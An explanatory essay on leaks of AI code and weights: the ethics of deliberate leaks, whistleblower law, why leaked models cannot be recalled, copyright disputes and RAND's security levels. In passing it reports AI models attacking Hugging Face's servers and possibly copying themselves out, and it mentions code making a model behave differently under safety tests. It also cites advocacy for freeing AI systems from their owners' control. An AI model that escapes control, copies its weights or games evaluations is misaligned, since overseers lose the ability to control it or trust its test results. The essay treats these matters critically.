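Someone who deliberately leaks an AI system may sincerely believe that the leak will benefit the public. They could argue that outsiders need to inspect powerful systems, that the owner is hiding a danger, or that one company should not hold so much power. These concerns are serious, but an insider could usually act on them by giving documents to a regulator, which is far less dangerous than publishing weights.

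### Who has argued for it

Hardly anyone seems to have publicly urged insiders to leak a model. People who want more openness usually want owners to publish their own systems. After LLaMA leaked, Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) described some researchers' hope that outside scrutiny would reveal faults a company had missed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar case for open models. A leaker can use this argument too, but it concerns models whose owners choose to publish them.

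A funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support projects, comes a little closer to addressing unauthorised release. Its author planned a guide for whistleblowers and wanted to contact journalists and YouTubers. Both were meant to help insiders reveal secret information, though not necessarily a model.

The argument had a practical test in 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, for fear of misuse. Connor Leahy trained a model of the same size, announced that he would publish it, and asked for arguments against doing so. The replies persuaded him not to. In *Addendum*, he admitted that his copy was much weaker. On one test of predicting text, where lower scores are better, it scored 43.79, compared with 18.67 for OpenAI's model. He still withheld it, partly because someone might have used it as a shortcut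 to a stronger model.

By contrast, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published the weights of their own copy of GPT-2. They pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's delay relied on the model being difficult to rebuild. Cohen said that publication would help researchers guard against future abuse, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. OpenAI released the full version that November.

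The outsiders had trained the weights of both copies themselves, so neither was a leak. But like a leaker, they had to decide whether it was right to give the public something its developer had chosen to withhold. The Brown researchers had a good reason to release theirs, because others could make the same model cheaply. Someone who leaked a leading model in 2026 could argue only that a similar open-weight model would probably appear within months.

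### Would publication expose a hidden danger?

Suppose an employee learns that a model can help amateurs make a biological weapon, and that the company has concealed the test results. Publishing the source code would prove very little, because it does not show what the model has learned. Publishing the weights would let outsiders repeat the tests, but would also give everyone access to the model's help in making a weapon. Publishing the test results and the managers' emails about them would expose the concealment directly.

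An insider does need some kind of proof. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers how a whistleblower could convince people that a laboratory was secretly making very rapid progress. Participants expected the public to dismiss an unsupported claim as hype, and suggested that the whistleblower take examples of the models' research.

Code can be the best evidence when the wrongdoing is in the code itself. A company might write software that makes a model behave more cautiously whenever it detects a safety test. Even then, an insider would need to reveal only the relevant lines. The Claude Code leak exposed an unreleased model's rate of false claims, but that figure was in an engineer's comment, which anyone with access could have copied on its own.

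The public has also learned of a serious danger without a leak. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, Hugging Face announced the July 2026 attack on its servers, and days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. This case is only partly reassuring, because the disclosure depended on Hugging Face noticing the attack.

### Could a regulator or researcher inspect the system instead?

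Documents may not settle the matter if the company calls them outdated or misleading. Someone independent then has to examine the model, but doesn't need a public copy to do so. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and obtain access to the models for evaluation. It can also order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

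Inspection can sometimes settle questions that publishing a model cannot. After the attack on Hugging Face, *…but have the weights left the server?* called on OpenAI to show that its models had not copied themselves to someone else's computer. Investigators could look for evidence in network records. Publishing the weights would make the question harder to answer, because many other people would then have copies.

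Vetted researchers could do similar work by testing a model on the owner's computers. Sending them the files is dangerous, as the LLaMA leak showed. The owner could also publish part of the system. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) suggested releasing the code for a system's objective, which defines what the training rewards, without the code that pursues it. The public could then judge the goal without being able to build the system. She considered it extremely unsafe to release all the code for a human-level AI before extensive testing. Her proposal would reveal less about today's language models, because their behaviour depends heavily on training data and on human or automated judgements of their answers.

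These alternatives require a regulator with enough expertise or a cooperative owner. They also leave the company in control of the model, so they do little for someone whose main concern is the concentration of power. But a leaker with this concern is, like the company, deciding for everyone, and cannot reverse the decision.

### Releasing a system for its own sake

A few people argue that AI systems deserve freedom. The Salon commentary *Afraid AI will overpower humanity?* (2025) presents AI as a possible new form of sentient life that should have rights, including the rights to rewrite its own code and to reproduce. It imagines a digital "Underground Railroad", named after the network that helped enslaved people escape in the United States, to get AI systems out of their owners' control. Its practical proposals are campaigns, open-source development and legal recognition, and it does not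 call for anyone to leak a particular model. Yampolskiy had already listed machine-rights campaigners among the people who might free a confined system.

The argument depends on the system being able to have experiences, and nobody has shown that any current model can. The commentary mentions a survey of 300 people in which 67% believed AI to be conscious, but this is not evidence that they are right.

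Support for strong AI rights is low even among people who might be sympathetic. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports a September 2025 survey of 353 people who use AI for this purpose. Only 8% thought advanced AI should eventually have rights similar to those of humans, while 38% favoured limited rights and 34% favoured none. In a survey of more than 500 American law professors cited in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, just over 6% gave some AI systems legal standing. Neither survey measured support for leaking a model, which is presumably lower still.

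The closest thing to a popular campaign concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The #keep4o community demanded that OpenAI publish the model's text-only weights. A related petition had 1,234 signatures the next day (Damore, 2026, *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*), very few compared with the number of ChatGPT users. Much of the petition is about what those users had lost, and it asked OpenAI itself to publish.

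Release could also harm the system itself. *Model welfare and open source* tells the fictional story of Miguel, whose scanned brain is shared without his permission until people are using millions of copies of him for forced labour and experiments. The post argues that if a model can suffer, anyone with its weights can make it suffer, and nobody can take the weights back. A commenter replied that a company might also mistreat or delete a model, and that people who care about an old model are more likely than abusers to keep running it. It's unclear whether release would do the model more harm than good. Either way, a leak would not free the model, because whoever ran each copy would control it.

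### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that releasing a model would do more harm than good, and that 20 employees could each release it. All of them want what is best for the public, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that release is right. If they judge independently, the chance that all 20 avoid this mistake is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one of them releases the model is about 64%.

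Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If *N* people each independently have a chance *p* of wrongly deciding to release the code, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Whether the code is released depends on the person with the most favourable view of release, even if the average view is sensible.

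| People able to release the model | Chance that at least one wrongly does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

Bostrom and colleagues describe a historical case that resembles a leak. In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed this secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They worked out the mechanism and published it, accepting that this might help other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

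They propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, and describe several ways to do so.

Someone considering an unauthorised release can first share information and discuss the decision with others, as Leahy did when deciding whether to release his copy of GPT-2. This is harder for an employee who would lose their job for mentioning a planned leak, or who cannot explain the danger without spreading dangerous information.

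People can also correct for the curse on their own. Someone inclined to release a model should ask what it would mean if everyone else with the same opportunity had decided against it. In the 20-person example, each person's chance of error would have to fall from 5% to about 0.26% to reduce the chance that at least one of them errs to 5%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the problem affects people who fail to correct for it, and is not inevitable whenever several people can act.

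Another approach is to let the group decide, even if some members still disagree. People could follow existing laws and procedures, or hold a majority vote. If each person has the same 5% chance of error, the probability that 11 or more of the 20 would wrongly vote for release is less than one in a billion. If a vote is impossible, each person can imagine one and release the model only if they think most of the others would agree.

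### Do colleagues judge independently?

The 64% figure assumes that the employees make mistakes independently, but people at one company hear the same arguments from the same managers, and many own its shares. If all 20 always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful release would be only 5%.

Fear may also reduce the chance of a wrongful release. If the judgements are independent but only one in ten of the people who wrongly favour release would dare to act, the chance that at least one does so falls from 64% to about 10%. Unfortunately, the same fear would stop people who were right to want to expose something. *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, a guide by someone who describes facing a threat of their own, warns that people who raise problems at AI laboratories sometimes end up isolated and vulnerable. That is one person's account, but the problem is familiar in other industries.

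Bostrom and colleagues discuss the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the others with access presumably opposed a leak, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote could include outsiders affected by the decision. They also accept that their advice could make a group's bias against acting alone worse if that bias is already strong. At an AI company, the people most worried about a project may already have resigned, which would bias a vote among the remaining staff.

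*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, conformity and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone, and that society has gained a great deal from those who did so anyway. But it accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need particular caution.

A bias towards silence is a good reason to make it easier for employees to report dangers, but a much weaker reason to publish weights. Ellsberg gave the public information about what its government had done, whereas published weights also give people the means to do harm.

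### What whistleblower laws protect

California and the European Union both protect employees who report certain dangers or breaches of the law. California's rules are part of SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rules protect | Employees, but only those responsible for critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | People who learn of a breach through work, including contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff |
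| What they can report | A catastrophic danger, as SB 53 defines it, or a breach of the law | A suspected breach of EU law, including the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
| Whom they can tell | The state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company; for breaches of the law, other government agencies too | The company's reporting channel or a public authority |
| Whether they can tell the public | No explicit protection | Yes, under narrow conditions |

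An employee in California needs reasonable cause to believe that their report is true. If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report, according to the text printed by FindLaw. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the employee monthly updates.

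*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, identifies several gaps in the law's protections. A danger counts as catastrophic only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models for dangers. If the company has broken no law, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene.

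SB 53 would probably not protect someone who published code or weights, because the public is not among the permitted recipients. An employee who sent relevant code to the Attorney General would have a better case, since the law protects the disclosure of "information" and does not exclude code. Publishing weights could also cause the kind of event the law is meant to prevent, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, that results in death, injury or loss of property.

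The European rules allow public disclosure in more cases. According to Koivula and Koch's guide for potential whistleblowers, a person can go public if a report has brought no adequate response, normally after three months. They can do so immediately if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if they have good grounds to fear retaliation or collusion between the authorities and the company. Countries have put these conditions into national law in different ways, and it is unclear whether the rules cover dangers from a model that a company uses only internally.

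Even a whistleblower who meets these conditions may disclose trade secrets only if this is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. A company's private code and weights would normally be trade secrets. Publishing weights would rarely be necessary, because a report or test results would usually be enough to expose the breach. Disclosing a few lines of code might be allowed if they were themselves evidence of the breach.

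People who work with providers of general-purpose models can also report to the AI Office anonymously and attach documents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

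Three months could be too long to wait if the danger is immediate, and an employee in California has no clear legal protection for going to the press if the authorities ignore them. An employee in that situation might be morally justified in publishing test results without legal protection. The same reasoning would rarely justify publishing the weights, since that would give everyone access to the dangerous system.

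## Can a leaked system be recalled?

A developer can often persuade large websites to remove leaked files, but it cannot retrieve the copies that people have already saved. Removal makes leaked code or weights harder to find, and the threat of a lawsuit can keep law-abiding companies from using them. Neither stops someone from running a model on their own computer. Courts also have not settled whether copyright covers model weights.

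### Why copies outlast removal

Within hours of a popular leak, the files exist in many places. Anyone can fork a GitHub repository in seconds, and other sites may host complete copies. A torrent like the one that spread LLaMA has no central copy to delete. Many people also save the files privately, and the owner cannot know who they are.

Some hosts are in countries where an American takedown notice has no legal force. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that rewritten versions of Claude Code stayed available on decentralised platforms outside US jurisdiction after Anthropic acted against direct copies.

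Removing nearly every copy is not enough. If 10,000 people download a model and 99.9% of them later delete it, ten people still have copies, and any one of them can put it back online.

A dispute over DVDs showed as early as 1999 how hard it is to withdraw code once it is online. The film industry scrambled the films on DVDs with a secret system called CSS, and that October a program for unscrambling them, DeCSS, appeared online. According to the California judge Premo (2004), in *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner*, the industry's lawyers sent 66 letters in November demanding its removal, and about 25 of the sites came down. By late December, at least 118 web pages in 11 countries had shown the program or linked to it, and about 93 still did. The industry's lawsuit then provoked programmers into spreading the code further, some by handing out diskettes at the courthouse and others by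 printing parts of the code on T-shirts.

The weights of a leading model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so fewer people can store and share them than could share DeCSS, which was a tiny program. That may slow the spread, but LLaMA's largest version spread even though it took up 130 gigabytes.

Writers on AI risk warn that nobody can permanently take a leaked model out of use. Copies keep running even if the developer switches off its own, discovers a dangerous fault or goes out of business. People may eventually abandon an old model for a better one, as many did when Meta published LLaMA's successors, but the developer doesn't control when that happens.

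### The developer's options

The first steps are technical and take hours or days. Legal action takes longer, and the owner has to find someone to take action against.

| Step | What it achieves for code | What it achieves for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the source | Stops new downloads from the owner | Stops new downloads from the owner, but a torrent carries on without it |
| Replace exposed keys | Locks out anyone who found a password in the files | Helps prevent a second theft, but the stolen copy needs no password |
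| Repair exposed flaws | Protects customers who install the update | Protects only the owner's hosted model |
| Warn users | Helps people avoid fake copies | Lets defenders prepare for misuse |
| Send takedown notices | Removes exact copies from cooperative sites, but rewrites may survive | Makes the model harder to find |
| Sue | May bring compensation or stop a competitor from using the code | May deter companies, but rarely reaches anonymous users |
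| Publish officially | Gives outsiders a lawful version with security updates | Gives outsiders a lawful, documented version, but makes the model easier to get |

Anthropic withdrew the faulty version of Claude Code in March 2026 and skipped from version 2.1.87 to 2.1.89, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Code from the February 2025 leak, which had revealed how the tool connected to the company's internal systems (Fortune, 2026), kept circulating after a similar withdrawal. By March 2025, someone had used it to build OpenAGI, a coding assistant that did not require users to log in. Anthropic complained to GitHub, which acted against the whole network of 15 repositories (Anthropic, 2025). After a second notice, GitHub acted against a network of 438 (Anthropic, 2025).

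Leaked code sometimes contains passwords or access keys, which the owner can cancel and replace. Anthropic told Axios that the 2026 leak had exposed none. Replacing keys would also have cut off the people who used Mythos Preview without permission, but it has no effect on someone who already has a working copy of the weights.

Repairing flaws also matters after a leak of weights. Attackers who have the model can privately test millions of requests, look for ones that get past its safety training, and then use them on the hosted version. The developer can respond by retraining the hosted model or adding filters. Warnings cost even less, and after the Claude Code leak they could have helped limit the clearest harm to outsiders, which came from fake copies that installed malware.

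### The Claude Code takedown

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) gives American websites a strong reason to remove material when a copyright owner complains. A site that acts promptly keeps its legal protection against lawsuits over what its users post. The owner must identify the original work and the copies, and state in good faith that nobody authorised the copies. No judge examines the claim before the site removes the material. A user who objects can send a counter notice, and the site normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

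Since *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub has not automatically disabled a repository's forks when it takes the repository down, unless the notice explicitly includes them. But if a copyright owner reports a network of more than 100 repositories and asserts that most of the forks infringe as much as the original, GitHub may disable the whole network.

Anthropic made that assertion after the 2026 leak. The repository it reported, nirholas/claude-code, belonged to a network of more than 8,100 repositories, and GitHub disabled all of them, including many that contained no leaked code. Anthropic also runs a public Claude Code repository with examples and documentation. People who had forked that one lost their forks too, presumably because GitHub treated both as part of one network. PiunikaWeb reports that the programmer Theo lost a fork in which he had only edited a "skill", a set of instructions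 for the tool. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called the takedown an abuse of the DMCA.

Boris Cherny, Claude Code's creator, replied that Anthropic had not intended this and was working with GitHub to fix it. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the company narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks within hours, and that GitHub could then reinstate the rest.

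Reports of the takedown often exaggerate how much leaked code it removed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* repeats the Wall Street Journal's figure of more than 8,000 copies and adaptations. If Anthropic's narrower request was accurate, only 97 of the disabled repositories were direct copies that the company still wanted removed. Jenkins and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* also describe 8,100 separate requests, but under GitHub's network rule a single notice could have disabled that many repositories.

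The problem is wider than Anthropic's case. Jenkins cites GitHub's figures for 2025, when 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice. Some developers have proposed that complainants pay a deposit, refundable if the claim is sound. GitHub says it lets copyright owners revise or retract a notice, and gives users about one business day to make changes when only some files need changing. Neither rule protected the owners of the legitimate forks.

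### Claw-code

Within hours of the leak, Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rebuild Claude Code's core design in the programming language Python, and published the result as claw-code before dawn. It gained 50,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, in two hours, according to WaveSpeed's *What Is claw-code?*. *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (Freire, 2026) reports 100,000 in a day, which made it the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. Elon Musk's company xAI gave the project free use of its Grok model, which Jin said had greatly helped.

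Jin welcomed the attention as a chance for more people to build software. Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* quotes Jin's examples of cardiologists making apps for patients and lawyers automating permit approvals.

Anthropic aimed its notices at direct copies, and claw-code was still online at the end of April. The project claims that independent audits found no proprietary Anthropic code in it. According to its disclaimer, the repository is "now" centred on Python instead of the leaked snapshot, which suggests it may once have contained the leaked files. The current version could infringe Anthropic's copyright even if it contains none of the original lines.

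### What an independent rewrite requires

American copyright law protects the way a programmer expresses an idea in code, but not the idea or the method, so anyone may write a new program that does the same job. However, the copyright owner controls translations and other adaptations that reproduce protected expression (derivative works). Rewriting a TypeScript program in Python can therefore infringe the original program's copyright.

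Freire, a lawyer, explains that Anthropic could argue that claw-code infringes if it captures the original's architecture and structure, even without copying a line. Anthropic would have to show that those features were people's creative choices and were not dictated by the program's function. Ball (2026), in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*, therefore oversimplifies in writing that copyright stops applying once someone changes the order of a program's operations.

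The safest way to prove that a program was written independently is to use a clean room. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which one team studies the original and writes a specification of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original, then writes new code from the specification alone. If the two programs still resemble each other, the owner of the new one can argue that the task required the similarities.

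*Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) closely resembles the situation after a leak. An employee had brought a competitor's source code to Altai and used it in one of its products. When Altai found out, it had other programmers rewrite the copied parts without access to the copied code. The court held Altai liable for the first version but not for the rewrite. The court compared the programs only after setting aside features that efficiency or outside constraints had dictated.

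An AI agent that reads leaked code and writes the replacement does the work of both clean-room teams. WaveSpeed describes claw-code as a clean-room rewrite, but also says that Jin built it by reading the structure of the original harness. By the traditional standard, these statements contradict each other. Jenkins thinks claw-code probably lacks originality and is therefore a derivative work. A stricter procedure, in which one agent writes the specification and another writes the code, might not be enough. Mandel and colleagues point out that the model writing the code may have seen the original in its training data, which becomes more likely once leaked code has spread across the web.

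Programmers sometimes offer a low similarity score as proof that rewritten code is independent of the original. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a library that detects how a text file is encoded, used AI to rewrite it and released it under a looser licence. The original author objected, and the maintainer replied that the new version was at most 1.29% similar to the previous one.

Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of evidence in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*. They gave AI agents the source code of six open-source projects and told them to redesign each one from scratch, then repair it until it passed a fixed set of tests. Three agents each rewrote every project three times. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% for similarity to the original, and 34 of those also passed the tests. The scores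 also varied when the same agent repeated the same task, and in 7 of the 18 pairings of a project with an agent, they fell on both sides of the 25% line. Finding little or no matching text in an audit of claw-code would therefore be very weak evidence of how Jin made it.

Jin could also claim fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts have accepted that a company may copy a program temporarily to learn how it works, if it has no other way to reach the parts that copyright doesn't protect. But in *Atari v. Nintendo* (1992), Atari's lawyers had obtained Nintendo's source code from the US Copyright Office under false pretences, and the court ruled that fair use did not cover copying from an unauthorised copy. The Supreme Court has since doubted whether bad faith matters to fair use, so that ruling may carry less weight today. Freire thinks a close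 rewrite of Claude Code would have a weak fair use defence anyway, because it competes with the original.

Anthropic has itself argued for a broad reading of fair use. When authors sued the company for downloading pirated books, it argued that the piracy should not matter if it eventually put the books to a transformative use, one with a new purpose. Ball notes that this argument is in tension with Anthropic's takedown campaign. The judge rejected the argument, and Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion. A developer accused of misusing leaked code could cite Anthropic's argument, but would also have to address the judge's rejection of it.

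According to *Vibe Coding*, no court had ruled by August 2026 on whether an AI rewrite counts as independent when the developer gave the AI the original code.

### Copyright in AI-written code and in weights

Anthropic also has to show that it owns a copyright in Claude Code. AI reportedly wrote about 90% of the code, and *Vibe Coding* quotes Cherny as saying, "I haven't edited a single line since November". American copyright law requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held that an AI system cannot be an author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

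It is harder to say how much a person must contribute for copyright to apply. In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, the artist Jason Allen is challenging the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture he made by giving an image generator hundreds of instructions. The case may provide guidance, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). It was still undecided in July, when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

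Freire thinks Anthropic can probably claim some protection, because its engineers may have made creative choices in selecting, arranging and revising what the AI wrote. This protection would be enough for a notice against someone who copied the entire program, since the copy would include the human contributions. It is a weaker basis for acting against claw-code, because Anthropic would have to show that Jin's version reproduced the parts people created, and it might not know which parts those were.

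The case for copyright in weights is weaker still. Engineers choose the data, the design of the network and the training settings, but an automated process calculates the billions of numbers. A developer could argue that the numbers reflect its creative choices. An opponent could reply that nobody chose any of them, and that they work together more like a machine part than a text. As of late 2026, no court appears to have settled the matter. In the Stable Diffusion case, the English court ruled that the weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures, which is a separate question from whether copyright protects the weights.

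Owners send takedown notices for weights anyway, as Meta and Anlatan did, and websites often comply. A site that ignores a valid notice risks losing its legal protection, and it gains little by defending a stranger's upload. The notices may therefore keep working for years without anyone testing whether copyright covers weights. If a court ruled that it does not, owners would have to rely on contracts and trade-secret law.

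### When a secret stops being secret

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. It does not require a human author, so it covers AI-written code and is a better fit for weights. However, a leak can destroy the secrecy on which this protection depends.

The DVD dispute tested this. Andrew Bunner, a programmer who wanted people to play DVDs on the Linux operating system, had posted DeCSS on his website. In January 2000, a California court ordered him and others to stop publishing it. The trial judge feared that otherwise anyone who stole a secret could destroy it by posting it online as quickly and widely as possible.

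In 2004, the Court of Appeal reversed the order. Premo reasoned that hundreds of websites had posted the program before the industry sued, so forbidding one man to publish it protected nothing. Even someone who knew the information came from a wrongful act would not necessarily be liable for repeating it once it was public knowledge. The court acknowledged that an anonymous person, or one without money, could permanently destroy a valuable secret and leave nobody to hold responsible.

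Even under this ruling, a secret posted online can stay protected if the posting is too obscure or brief to reach the people who would profit from it. The person who originally misused a secret can still owe damages after everyone has learned it, and a court can take away the head start that a competitor gained by using the secret early. The ruling also concerned only a temporary order on a limited record. The industry group had dropped its case the month before, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004), so no trial settled whether CSS was still a secret.

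By this reasoning, Anthropic would struggle to stop the public from sharing Claude Code's source, which thousands of programmers had within hours. It might have a case against a competitor that downloaded the files early and built a product from them. California's statute also covers people who learn a secret through someone else's mistake, if they know that it is a secret and that it was disclosed by mistake before they materially change their position. The competitor would reply that Anthropic had made the same packaging error a year earlier and so had not made reasonable efforts to prevent it.

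The competitor could also argue that the code was never much of a secret, because Anthropic had given every customer the packed version. Mandel and colleagues argue that AI has made it so easy to take such programs apart that software people can download may no longer qualify as a trade secret. But they regard software that stays on the owner's servers as fully protected, because customers can observe only its behaviour. Weights on a company's servers are in a similar position until they leak. If a thief publishes them, the owner can still pursue the thief, but an order against everyone else becomes harder to obtain as more people get the file.

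### Free speech

Someone who republishes leaked code in the United States may claim First Amendment protection. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California accepted that code can be speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it held that a judge may forbid a person to publish a trade secret if they know, or should know, that it was obtained improperly. Bunner had posted technical information for people to use, and the court saw no contribution to public debate in it.

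In that decision, the court assumed that CSS was still a secret. The Court of Appeal then found no good evidence that it was, so the order was an unlawful restraint on Bunner's speech. Together, the two rulings give more protection to people who republish material after it has spread than to those who helped spread it.

The First Amendment gives stronger protection to true information about matters of public concern. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court protected broadcasters who had played an illegally recorded telephone call about a labour dispute, because they had taken no part in the recording. The Court expressly did not decide whether this protection extends to trade secrets. Under this reasoning, a journalist who quoted the leaked comment about Capybara's rate of false claims would have a much better defence than someone who posted all 512,000 lines of code.

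Free speech is also a weaker defence against other kinds of claim. American courts have often upheld orders against copyright infringement despite free-speech objections. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted DeCSS on its website, because the DMCA bans distributing tools for breaking copy protection.

No court appears to have decided whether publishing weights is speech. The California court's reasoning would be hard to apply to weights, because nobody can read ideas directly from billions of numbers the way programmers can from source code. Researchers do study weights to understand how a model works, so a publisher could argue that weights convey information to specialists. Even if a court agreed, it would have to weigh the publisher's interest in speech against the harm the model could do.

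### Accepting the leak

An owner may decide that fighting copies is not worth the effort. In 2026, programmers used AI to rebuild several commercial video games from the finished products. Bethesda sent a takedown notice over a version of its game *Fallout*. According to Mandel and colleagues, Microsoft responded to similar projects by setting up a group called Xbox Labs instead of fighting them. Mistral likewise left its leaked model Miqu online.

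Publishing leaked code officially can make sense once competitors have read it. Outsiders get a version they can lawfully use and the owner can keep secure, and some may contribute improvements. The owner should first remove anything still secret, because it would otherwise give up its claims to material that few people had noticed.

Whether the owner should officially release leaked weights depends on how far the copies have spread and what the model can do. If an ordinary model is already on thousands of computers, an official release adds little danger and lets the owner document its faults. If only a few people have a dangerous model, an official release would give it to everyone who had failed to find the leaked copy. The leaked files may also be incomplete or of reduced quality, as Miqu's were, in which case an official release would give their holders a better model.

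## How do developers try to prevent leaks?

Developers protect weights mainly by keeping them on a small number of guarded servers and limiting who can copy them. Code and algorithmic insights are harder to protect, because many employees use them every day and can remember the ideas. A company can keep out amateurs and opportunistic criminals without slowing its research much, but keeping out the most capable states would mean changing how its staff live and work, and might require government help.

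### Why weights are easier to guard

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, so a company has a good chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them. Most people who use a model don't need to read its weights, so the company can give them an interface that passes requests to the model and returns its answers without revealing the weights.

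The architecture, meaning the structure of the network before training, takes up far less space than the trained weights. Researchers need to know it to improve the model, and engineers need to know it to make the model run faster. Any of them could memorise it and take it out of the building.

Copying a trillion weights at two bytes each would take about 44 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, while copying the 59.8-megabyte file that exposed Claude Code's source would take about five seconds.

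Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report, that some of the most valuable algorithmic insights could leak without anyone copying a file, through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Such insights are worth stealing because they reduce the computing power that AI needs. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the amount needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

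RAND's standard for weights requires companies at its second level and above to store them only on servers, never on laptops. Researchers could hardly work if the same rule applied to insights, which are also found in code, documents, slides and messages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think completely isolating insights may be impossible.

### RAND's five security levels

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies. It identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, and defined five levels of security by the attacker each should stop. The 2026 report keeps those vectors and adds six that matter more for insights, such as the risk from former employees. Its five levels match the earlier ones. A company first meets a suitable level for its weights and then adds measures for its insights, but it can choose different levels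 for the two.

| Level | The attacker it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds for insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Software that detects intruders on important computers |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Encrypted disks, sharing only with teams that need the information, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Sensitivity labels on documents, monitoring of staff behaviour, a ban on personal devices for research |
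| 4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and up to $10 million | Isolated networks, two-person access, limits on foreign travel |
| 5 | A top state's team of 1,000 with years and up to $1 billion | Government-style vetting, no remote work, living quarters on site |

At the lowest level, most protection comes from ordinary precautions such as strong passwords and two-factor authentication. The middle level requires a formal programme against insider threats, because a single knowledgeable employee can leak an insight. The company also divides its research into compartments, each with its own list of authorised people. Staff begin to notice the restrictions at this level, but defence contractors already work under similar ones.

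At the top level, people work on the most sensitive insights in shielded buildings with no connection to outside networks. Nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments. The company buys equipment for different compartments through separate suppliers, in case a state has tampered with one of them. Such facilities can take years to build. Even then, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that a company could plausibly claim to stop most of the top states' highest-priority operations.

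The 2026 report concludes that companies can probably start on the first three levels now, but may need help from national security agencies for the upper two. It does not specify which insights deserve protection. Some insights are hard to hide once a product is on sale, because outsiders can infer them from how the model behaves.

These conclusions rest on the judgement of 20 experts, most of them security specialists. Only one had expertise in AI research and only one in AI safety, so the group was better placed to judge threats than the effect of its proposals on research. The experts agreed that people were the main risk and that compartmentalisation was essential. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproof rooms. Former intelligence staff tended to consider these necessary, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money.

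### Access limits and two-person approval

Anthropic (2026) lists its main access controls in a non-binding plan from October 2024. Researchers would get tools that work without direct access to the weights. An employee who needed direct access would have to give a reason, confirm their identity with a physical security key and get approval. The access would be temporary and as narrow as possible.

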